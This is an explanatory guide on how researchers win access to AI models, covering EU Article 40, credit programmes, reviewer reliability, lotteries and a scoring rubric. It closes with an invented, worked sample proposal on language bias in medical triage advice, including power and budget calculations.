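The research must also concern either systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to fundamental rights or elections, or the measures platforms take against them. A study of whether a service gives women worse advice about pay could qualify, since discrimination concerns fundamental rights.

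The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act (a detailed regulation under the main law) that took effect on 29 October 2025. The coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose an alternative.

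Applicants under Article 40 don't compete with one another, which is a more basic difference from a credit programme than the choice of reviewer. If ten teams meet the conditions, all ten qualify, and the coordinator doesn't have to decide which has the best idea. That removes much of the judgement reviewers tend to disagree on, though coordinators still have to decide what is "necessary" and "proportionate".

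Article 40 may not help someone who studies a chatbot. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, but researchers gain rights only if a service has also been designated. Applicants can check the Commission's current list of designated services. An assistant inside a designated platform, such as Grok on X, may come under the rules as part of that platform. In either case, the law gives researchers access to data, not API credits.

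The procedure for vetted researchers is too new to have much of a record. A team that applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for the coordinator's decision. Another part of Article 40 has a longer record. It entitles researchers to data that is already public on a platform, without vetting by a coordinator. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. A legal right is stronger than a company's promise, but researchers may still have to wait for a regulator to enforce it.

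### Whether reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 real applications for cancer research. The reviewers followed NIH's instructions, wrote critiques and scored each application.

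Pier and colleagues found essentially no agreement among reviewers. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how many strengths and weaknesses an application had and how serious a weakness had to be to lower the score. Pier and colleagues concluded that the result depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

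This result may not apply more widely. All 25 applications eventually won funding, 16 of them at the first attempt, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good proposals. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that restricting a sample to the best applications can push measured agreement towards zero even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range.

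Agreement between reviewers can be expressed as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and reviewers' personal judgements each have a variance of 1, the share is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Among the best applications, the variance in quality might be only 0.1. The share then falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9%, even though the reviewers are as consistent as before.

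The NeurIPS conference tested its reviewers on a full range of submissions in 2014, when it sent 166 papers to two separate committees that didn't know which papers they shared. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran that year's conference, look back at the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The committees reached different decisions on 43 papers, or 26%, but most of their agreement was on which papers to reject. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Each accepted about 26% of the shared papers, so if they had chosen at random at that rate, that figure would have been 74%. The reviewers therefore did better than chance but were far from consistent.

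NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with about 10% of a much larger pool of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that a second review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The analysis also suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the choice more arbitrary, which is a concern for an access programme with thousands of applicants and few awards.

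Cortes and Lawrence also followed the papers for several years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relation to later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the same pattern is plausible for research proposals, since it is easier to spot a missing control group than to foresee an important discovery.

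More reviewers would make scores more consistent. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers would correlate at 0.56. Averaging reduces the effect of personal taste, so reviewers need to score independently before they talk to each other.

### How far this applies to a short form

Reviewers could agree more or less about access forms than about 12-page grant applications. Applicants for access are probably much more varied than grant applicants. A pool of several thousand will include people who misunderstood the programme, people who want free credits for a business and perhaps some fraudsters. Two employees would agree about nearly all of these. OpenAI's three checks also require less judgement than ranking proposals by scientific promise.

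A two-paragraph proposal, however, leaves a reviewer to guess a great deal. One reviewer may assume that the applicant will check her automated grader against human graders, while another assumes that she won't. Reviewers with little time may also rely on the name of the applicant's university. Reviewers of short forms probably agree on the clearly unsuitable applications and disagree about the plausible ones, but neither company has published the data that would test this.

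An applicant should therefore draw only weak conclusions from a rejection, since it reflects one employee's preference, possibly formed in two minutes. If she meets the eligibility rules and the study fits the programme, it is reasonable to improve the unclear parts and apply again rather than abandon the question.

Luck also matters more the more awards a study needs. Adan and colleagues report that the team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources, including OpenAI's credit programme. If a study needs three awards and has an even chance of winning each, it will get all three only one time in eight. A proposal should say which parts of the study can go ahead with only some of the support.

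### Applications and reviews written with AI

Reviewers have traditionally taken the effort put into a proposal as a sign that the applicant was serious. A proposal that engaged with a programme's particular aims took time to write, so people who weren't serious seldom bothered. Language models have made such proposals much easier to write.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the effect in a different market, Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short projects. Before language models became widely available, clients were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job, but afterwards they weren't. Galdin and Silbert then built an economic model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least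 able fifth won 14% more.

The last two figures come from a simulation of an extreme case, and freelancers have ratings from earlier clients, which most applicants for credits lack. The mechanism still applies quite directly to a short application form. If every application reads well, reviewers have to rely on something else, such as a past paper or a well-known employer. That would hurt the early-career researchers whom OpenAI especially wants to reach.

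AI also increases the number of applications by making them easier to write. In 2025 NIH announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, after one person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original work. The cap is easy to enforce, but the rule on AI-developed text is harder to enforce because software that detects such text makes mistakes.

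An applicant can respond by including details learned from doing some of the work. At the example price of one cent an exchange, the salary researcher could run 100 exchanges for $1 and report the cost per reply and how much the replies varied. A model could invent those figures too, but a reviewer can check whether they are consistent with the sample size and the budget.

Reviewers use AI as well. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used detection software to estimate that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, wrote at least 15.8% of their reviews with AI assistance. These reviews tended to be more generous than other reviews of the same paper. Among similar papers near the acceptance threshold, those that received an AI-assisted review had a chance of acceptance 4.9 percentage points higher. The study didn't assign reviews at random,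 so some of that difference may have other causes.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says on its programme page whether it uses a model to help sort applications. With thousands arriving each month, the temptation to use one is probably strong. A model would apply the same instructions to every application, which a team of tired employees might not, but it could also make the same mistake thousands of times. A provider that uses one should compare its decisions with those of human reviewers, as a researcher does when checking an automated grader.

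### The case for discretion and the case against it

Providers have practical reasons to keep some discretion. Credits have a cash value, so people have an incentive to pose as researchers. If a company published every sign of a false application, impostors would learn which signs to avoid. Discretion also helps guard against misuse. An employee may have doubts about a biology project that no published rule quite covers, and Anthropic's biosecurity check gives her a way to act on those doubts.

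Cost is the third reason, and probably the most important for small awards. Suppose two reviewers each spend half an hour on an application, one of them spends another ten minutes explaining the decision, and their time costs $75 an hour. Each application then costs $87.50 to review. If one application in ten succeeds and each award is $1,000, the company spends $875 on review for every award. It could reasonably prefer to spend that money on more credits.

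Critics worry most that companies choose the people who examine them. In their proposal for a safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues write that admission to access programmes can depend on connections. They report a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI's employees improves a researcher's chances, and that people without connections may never hear back. They partly blame backlogs and small review teams. Like their evidence on suspensions, this comes from informal conversations, so it can't show how common favouritism is.

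It is hard to tell whether connections to a provider help applicants, as a case described by Adan and colleagues shows. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. Those employees may have helped the team get the credits, or they may have joined because the project was good. Even if connected applicants won twice as often, the reason might be that they write better proposals. A provider could find out by having a second group of reviewers score the applications with all names removed.

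Favouritism may extend beyond friends to research that is unlikely to embarrass the company. A reviewer could favour such research without noticing, by deciding that a critical project doesn't fit the programme's priorities. Fit is a legitimate criterion for a company that pays for the research, but it is also the easiest one to interpret loosely.

Companies can also benefit from the researchers they select. Under the AI for Science rules, researchers who accept credits allow Anthropic to train models on the data they generate and, where the law permits, to use their names and photographs in advertising. These benefits give Anthropic an interest in who wins, though they don't show that it chooses applicants for their publicity value.

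Both sides have a good case, but for different kinds of access. The cost argument is strong for $1,000 of credits, which a rejected researcher can buy elsewhere or do without. It is much weaker for usage records or internal models, which have few applicants, are worth far more and are not available elsewhere. The company also has more to lose from what researchers given this access might find.

### Independent reviewers

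Longpre and colleagues would prefer outsiders to choose which researchers get access. A company would authorise universities, public bodies or civil society groups, and each would decide which of its own researchers to admit. The company could use API keys to trace requests to an organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse. They suggest trying this through the NAIRR Pilot, because AI companies already give it credits to distribute. Related proposals include a review board for access to large models, which researchers at Stanford suggested in 2022.

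The arrangement has worked elsewhere on a limited scale. The University of Michigan acts as the intermediary for data from the Meta election studies, so researchers don't have to ask Meta. But Longpre and colleagues point out that a company could still choose only a few partners or exclude organisations that criticise it. Researchers without a recognised institution would also still lack access.

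Independent reviewers address bias, but they would still disagree with one another as much as the reviewers at NIH and NeurIPS did. They also have no control over what happens after the award. Adan and colleagues found no long-term access that renewed automatically in the published terms of the programmes that supported African evaluation projects. A researcher chosen by an independent panel may still worry about how the company will react when she applies for more credits.

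### Lotteries and queues

If reviewers can't reliably rank the plausible applications, a programme could choose among them by lottery. OpenAI did this in August 2026 for the first 10,000 places in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, drawing from the eligible applicants. It had received more than 13,000 applications, which represented up to 65,000 places because each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. If every team wanted all five places and every application was eligible, each application had about a 15% chance.

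The lottery suited the programme's stated purpose. OpenAI said at launch that its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". In its credit programme, OpenAI does partly decide this, because it judges whether proposals fit its priorities.

OpenAI still influenced who could be selected in the random draw, because it wrote the eligibility rules. According to a letter that the University of Oklahoma sent to its staff about OpenAI's programme, applicants needed a paper from the past three years on one of three named preprint servers, which are websites where researchers post work before peer review. Even an excellent chemist would have been ineligible if she had published only in journals.

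OpenAI switched to a queue for the 50,000 grants it announced in November. It told people on the waiting list that it would email them instructions for activating their accounts before applications opened. A queue is simple to run, but it favours people who hear about the offer early and are free when it opens. This matters little if there are enough grants for everyone, which seems possible given that the first wave drew 13,000 applications. Even then, OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval to people who meet the criteria.

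Some research funders combine review with a lottery. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among the proposals that reviewers consider suitable. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for these grants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant. Support was higher among people who had won. The response rate was 39%, so the figures may not represent everyone who applied. Most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed the time they spent on their applications, so it may not save researchers much work.

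There are good reasons to award credits by partial lottery. Suppose 300 applicants pass OpenAI's checks each quarter and there are credits for 100. A draw gives each applicant a one-in-three chance, and someone who applies every quarter for a year has about an 80% chance of winning at least once. Under ordinary review, she might fail all four times because the same employee dislikes her topic. A lottery is less suitable for access to usage records, because a provider may be able to support only a few projects and a weak design wastes months of staff time.

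### Published criteria with reasons

Longpre and colleagues propose a fallback for companies that won't share the decision about which applicants get access. The company would publish its selection criteria, answer within a fixed period and give each applicant a reason. Other researchers could then see what kinds of work the company rejects and put pressure on it if it turned away legitimate research.

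An employee could choose the reason from a short list instead of writing a full review. The list might include "outside the programme's topics", "applicant not eligible", "research question unclear" and "suitable, but no credits left". If this took two minutes, it would cost $2.50 per application at the earlier rate, or $25 per award. The company could keep a vague category for suspected fraud so that impostors wouldn't learn how they were caught.

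Even with reasons this brief, an applicant whose topic doesn't fit would know to apply elsewhere, and one rejected because the credits ran out would know she could send the same proposal again. Without them, applicants may rewrite a sound design or keep submitting a study that the programme will never support. If the programme also published annual totals for each reason and the number of awards by country and type of institution, outsiders could look for patterns without seeing anyone's proposal.

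Published reasons make bias easier to notice but don't prevent it, because a reviewer who dislikes a critical project can still reject it as "outside the programme's topics". For small credit awards, giving short reasons and choosing among the suitable applications by lottery would probably deal with most of the problem at low cost. Decisions about internal data and models justify the greater expense of independent selection.

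### A rubric for applicants

Applicants can score their own drafts with the rubric below. An item gets 0 if the proposal doesn't address it, 1 if the answer is incomplete and 2 if a stranger could act on the answer. The last column shows whether each criterion is published by the programme or inferred from what a careful reviewer would probably want.

| Item | What earns 2 points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
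| Question | It names the system, task, comparison and outcome, and fits the programme's topics | Fit with topics: published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Precision: inference |
| Test | The data could contradict the hypothesis, or an exploratory study has a stopping rule and a standard for findings | Inference; OpenAI's 2025 form asked for hypotheses only "if applicable" |
| Design | The sample can detect the smallest effect that matters, and the measurements have been checked | Sound plan: published by NSF for grants. Inference for credits |
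| Need for access | It names a result that a lower level of access could not produce | Published in Article 40. Inference for company programmes |
| Feasibility | The budget follows from a pilot, and the team can start on time | Published by the NAIRR Pilot. Inference elsewhere |
| Risk | It covers sensitive topics, personal data and possible misuse | Biosecurity: published by Anthropic for AI for Science. Data security: published in Article 40. The rest: inference |
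| Openness | It discloses funding and commits to publishing the result whatever it shows | Funding and public results: published in Article 40. Inference for company programmes |

Applicants must first be eligible. A better design can't make up for being in an unsupported country or lacking the affiliation that OpenAI requires.

The total score is an unreliable guide because a proposal could score 12 out of 14 and still fail if its topic lies outside the programme. It therefore makes sense for an applicant to first fix any item with a zero. Which items matter most also depends on the request. The research question and the budget probably matter most for $1,000 of credits, while a request for usage records may depend on the need for access and the protection of privacy. No provider has published data showing which items predict success.

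She should also ask two colleagues outside the project to score the draft separately. If one gives the design 2 points and the other gives it 0, they probably had to guess at something the draft doesn't explain, and a reviewer at the company would have to guess too.

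## A sample proposal worked through with numbers

The proposal below is invented, and nobody has run the study. In it, a team wants to know whether a model recommends urgent care less often when a patient describes the same complaint in non-native English.

The answers follow the order of OpenAI's earlier *Researcher Access Program Application*. That form had no boxes for risks or publication plans, so the team covers both in its main answer. A real applicant would also give the full dated identifier of each model.

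### The proposal

> **Models.** We will use GPT-6.2 Sol for the main result and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra for secondary comparisons.
>
> **Research area.** Robustness
>
> **Question.** When a patient describes a condition that needs same-day care, does GPT-6.2 Sol recommend that care less often if the message is in non-native English?
>
> **Hypothesis.** The share of answers that recommend same-day care is at least 5 percentage points lower for non-native English. A 5-point drop would mean that one more patient in twenty is not told to seek care that day. The data will support the hypothesis if the 95% confidence interval for the change lies wholly below −5 points, and contradict it if the interval lies wholly above −5. Any other result will be inconclusive.
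>
> **Design.** We are writing 500 short cases. Three clinicians must agree independently that each one needs same-day care. Fifty people whose first language is Arabic, Bengali, Mandarin, Polish or Spanish will each turn ten cases into patients' messages. An editor will correct the English in a second copy without changing any symptom, duration or degree of pain. Both copies say that the patient lives in Manchester. Two more clinicians will each read one copy of every case, and we will keep only cases that both judge urgent.
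>
> We will use 40 cases for a pilot and 400 for the main study. Each model will answer each copy five times, in random order, with no added instructions. An automated grader that sees only the answer will record whether it recommends same-day care. Answers that only ask for more information will count as a no, and we will also report them separately. To check the grader, two people who don't know which copy was used will grade 300 answers. We expect a standard error of 1.5 points and a minimum detectable effect of 4.2 points.
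>
> **Role of the API.** Our claim concerns a model that people use now, so we could not test it on an open-weight model. Ordinary API access is enough, but we need credits because our department's $1,500 will go to the writers. Without credits we would test Sol alone, for about $135.
>
> **Risks and publication.** The cases are fictional and contain no personal data. Our ethics committee is reviewing the work with the writers. We will register the plan before the main run, publish the results, data and code whatever we find, and disclose the credits.
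>
> **Timeline.** The project will take six months from the arrival of the credits: two for the pilot and registration, one for the main run, one for the grading check and two for the paper.
>
> **Budget.** We request $700: $591 for the main study, $22 for the pilot and $87 in reserve.
>
> **People.** Both investigators need technical access.
>
> **Past research.** One of us has published on telephone triage. Neither has published on language models.

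### Why the team writes the cases this way

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The closest published study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians on three yes-or-no decisions, including whether a patient needed to see a clinician in person. The researchers used GPT-4o to change or remove the patient's gender in each case, and to make the tone of some cases more colourful or more uncertain. GPT-4o's own accuracy fell by about 10 points with the colourful tone.

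A rewrite can change the medical facts as well as the style. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The researchers caution that an unchanged yes or no doesn't prove two versions clinically equivalent. The invented team applies a similar check before running any model on the cases, and has people write the messages.

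The same study gives a reason to doubt the team's hypothesis. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. Non-native English might therefore raise the rate of urgent recommendations, and the confidence interval could show a change in either direction.

Other evidence makes a fall plausible. *Script Gap* (2025) examines messages in Indian languages, written in either their native script or the Latin alphabet. It describes a model that correctly interpreted a message about pain and fever after colon surgery but changed its triage decision depending on the script.

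Language can also suggest where a patient lives. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash one set of symptoms in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and in none in Japanese, although it rated severity almost identically. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell to 6.7%. When the Japanese prompt placed the patient in the United States, it rose to 46.7%. Both copies in the sample proposal therefore mention Manchester. Otherwise a Polish speaker's phrasing might lead the model to assume a Polish health system, and the team couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the English itself.

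Wong ran each condition 30 times but used a single case, and acknowledges that the effect may not hold for other cases, such as chest pain.

The editor and the clinicians must also check for words that play symptoms down. *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, in which minimised symptoms shifted its advice strongly towards less urgent care. If a writer changed "severe pain" to "some pain", less urgent advice might be a reasonable response to the milder complaint.

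### The power calculation

The standard error comes from the formula derived earlier, √((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*), where *n* is the number of cases and *k* the number of answers to each wording. The team assumes that *B*, the variance between cases, is 0.05. This means that the true effect of the wording differs from case to case with a standard deviation of about 22 points. It assumes that *W*, the variance within cases, is 0.20. With five answers per wording and 400 cases, the calculation is:

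√((0.05 + 0.20/5) / 400) = √(0.09 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 4.2 points. The table shows what other designs could detect under the same assumptions.

| Cases | Answers per wording | Total answers per model | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 7.1 points | 19.8 points |
| 50 | 40 | 4,000 | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
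| 400 | 1 | 800 | 2.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 20 | 16,000 | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |

A team that tests 50 cases and collects one answer to each wording would probably miss even a 10-point fall. The second and fourth designs use the same number of answers, but the design with more cases can detect an effect less than half as large.

Both variances are guesses until the pilot, in which Sol answers 40 cases ten times in each wording. Miller explains how to estimate them from repeated answers. Suppose the model recommends same-day care in nine of ten answers to one wording of a case and in seven of ten to the other. For each wording, the team adds up the squared distances of the answers from their average and divides by nine, because dividing by ten would tend to understate the variance. This gives 0.10 for the first wording and 0.23 for the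 second, which add up to 0.33 for the case. The team estimates *W* by averaging these sums over all 40 cases. To estimate *B*, it subtracts *W*/10 from the variance of the 40 observed differences.

Forty cases give only a rough estimate of *B*, but even if *B* were 0.08, the minimum detectable effect would be only 4.9 points. It would be more serious if the model recommended same-day care in nearly every answer to either wording, because the rate would then have little room to fall. The pilot would show this early enough for the team to choose less obvious emergencies.

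Standard errors can also be too small because the analysis leaves out a source of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the team's standard error were half the correct value, the true minimum detectable effect would be 8.4 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks its method by comparing two samples from the same model, where no real difference exists. The triage team could do the same with two sets of answers to the same wording. If its analysis found a significant gap in far more than one in twenty such comparisons, the standard error would be too small.

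### The budget

Each model gives 4,000 answers, so three models give 12,000. The team allows 300 input tokens per message and 500 output tokens per answer. For each answer, the grader reads 900 tokens (the answer plus 400 tokens of marking instructions) and writes 50. Models that reason before they answer also generate reasoning tokens, which OpenAI charges for as output.

The table uses $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's *Pricing* as of September 2026.

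| Use | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 answers | 3.6 million | 6 million | $134.40 |
| Grading | 10.8 million | 0.6 million | $55.20 |
| Subtotal | 14.4 million | 6.6 million | $189.60 |
| Reasoning, at 2,000 tokens per answer | None | 24 million | $480.00 |
| Total | 14.4 million | 30.6 million | $669.60 |

OpenAI guaranteed these promotional prices only until 21 November. Before the promotion, the model cost $5 and $30, according to Mint's *OpenAI slashes GPT-5.6 Sol API pricing by over 20%*. At those rates the study would cost $990, just under OpenAI's $1,000 cap.

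On 17 November OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) reports that Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while Astra costs $8 and $40. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5. With reasoning included, the answers would cost $102.40 from Sol, $409.60 from Astra and $51.20 from Terra. Grading at Sol's price adds $27.60, for a total of $590.80, which the proposal rounds to $591.

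The total cost also depends on how many reasoning tokens the models use. At Sol, Astra and Terra's current prices, 4,000 reasoning tokens per answer instead of 2,000 would bring the total to about $1,031, above the cap. The amount of reasoning depends partly on a setting that the researcher chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six levels for Sol, from none to max, with medium as the default. The team should name the level in its plan because it may affect the models' advice as well as the cost.

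In September, OpenAI also offered batch processing for its main models at half the standard price. If the same discount applies to the newer models, the main study would cost about $295. Batch answers take longer to arrive, but the delay hardly matters because no patient is waiting for them.

### The model and the product

A result from testing GPT-6.2 Sol through the API may not hold for the chatbot that patients use. Exame notes that OpenAI's launch announcement included Sol in several paid plans but not for free users. Many people with a medical question would therefore get another model. OpenAI lists a separate model, chat-latest, under the heading "ChatGPT". It may be closer to the product, but its name suggests that OpenAI will replace the model behind it, and the team needs a model that stays fixed.

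Patients can also continue the conversation. Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases under 16 conditions. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than it should have (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). OpenAI objected that the tool is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, according to DHInsights. It could make the same objection to the triage proposal, in which each patient sends only one message.

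The objection has some force, because a model that answers non-native speakers with more questions may still reach the right advice one message later. If the team reports these answers separately, readers can see whether they explain the fall. But a first answer that tells someone with a dangerous condition to wait can harm them if they stop reading there.

The team could try 40 of the cases by hand in ChatGPT, in both wordings. With one answer to each wording of each case, the team could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. This would show whether the product behaves very differently, but it could not replace the main study.

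### What a null result would mean

If the wording makes no difference to Sol, the study has about a 91% chance of producing an interval wholly above −5 points, which would contradict the hypothesis. The team could then say that any fall on these cases, with this model, is smaller than 5 points. An interval from −4 to +2, for example, would still allow a fall of 3 points.

The Mount Sinai study found no significant effect of race or gender, according to epocrates. That result means little unless we know how small an effect the study could have detected. If half of the 16 conditions described a man and half a woman, and the variances above apply, a study with 60 cases would reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more, and fewer than 60 of the cases were emergencies. The study could easily have missed a smaller but important difference.

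A null result would not rule out other differences. For example, the model might recommend same-day care equally often but explain the recommendation in English that a non-native reader finds hard to follow.

### The weak and strong versions by the rubric

The weak answers below are also invented. The scores use the rubric from the previous section, where a 2 means a stranger could act on the answer.

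| Item | Weak version | Score | Strong version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is ChatGPT biased against immigrants with health problems?" | 1 | One model, one decision and two wordings of the same case | 2 |
| Test | "We expect that the model may treat them differently." | 0 | A fall of at least 5 points, with a rule for contradicting it | 2 |
| Design | "We will ask 50 questions in good and bad English." | 1 | 400 checked cases, repeated answers, a power calculation and human grading | 1 |
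| Need for access | "We need the most advanced AI available." | 0 | A claim about a current model, and a list of what the team would drop without credits | 1 |
| Feasibility | "Three months. $1,000." | 1 | A schedule, and a budget based on assumed token counts | 1 |
| Risk | "There are no risks." | 0 | Personal data and ethics review | 2 |
| Openness | "We will publish if the results are interesting." | 0 | Registration, publication of any result and disclosure of the credits | 2 |
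| Total | | 3 | | 11 |

The strong version is longer, but it is better mostly because it includes decisions that the weak team hasn't made. The weak team could send its 50 questions tomorrow, but it would see the answers before deciding what counts as a different answer.

### Faults that remain in the strong version

The most serious fault is that the 4.2 points apply to a test of whether the fall differs from zero, while the hypothesis predicts a fall of at least 5 points. As in the salary study, the two figures must be added together, so the study has an 80% chance of supporting the hypothesis only if the true fall is at least 9.2 points. If the true fall were 7 points, the team would need about 1,760 cases to have the same chance.

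An easier remedy is to predict only that the rate falls, and to report separately whether the interval excludes a fall of 5 points. If the true fall were exactly 5 points, the study would have about a 91% chance of detecting it.

The calculation also doesn't account for clustering, which arises because each writer supplies about eight of the 400 cases. If the effects in one writer's messages have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 cases give only as much precision as about 235 independent cases, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 5.5 points. Using more writers with fewer cases each would lower it.

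The check on the grader is too small to reliably detect a bias as large as the predicted effect. The 300 answers include 150 for each wording. If the grader disagrees with people on 10% of them, the difference between its error rates for the two wordings has a margin of about 7 points either way. The risk of bias is probably modest because the grader never sees the patient's message, but the model may phrase its advice differently for the two groups. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 human-graded answers per wording.

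A reviewer might also question the budget. GPT-6.2 Astra accounts for most of the money, but the hypothesis isn't about Astra. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens. Replacing Astra with Luna would cut the cost of the main study to about $186 and still leave the team with two secondary models. If the team wants Astra because a more capable model might treat patients more equally, the proposal should say so.

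The token counts are guesses too. The team could measure them before it applies by buying 100 answers from Sol for about $3.

Finally, the team discards every case in which a clinician reading one of the messages no longer sees an emergency. This keeps the comparison valid, but it also removes messages that are hard for anyone to understand. Patients who are frightened or in pain may write many such messages, and the study would not show how the model responds to them.
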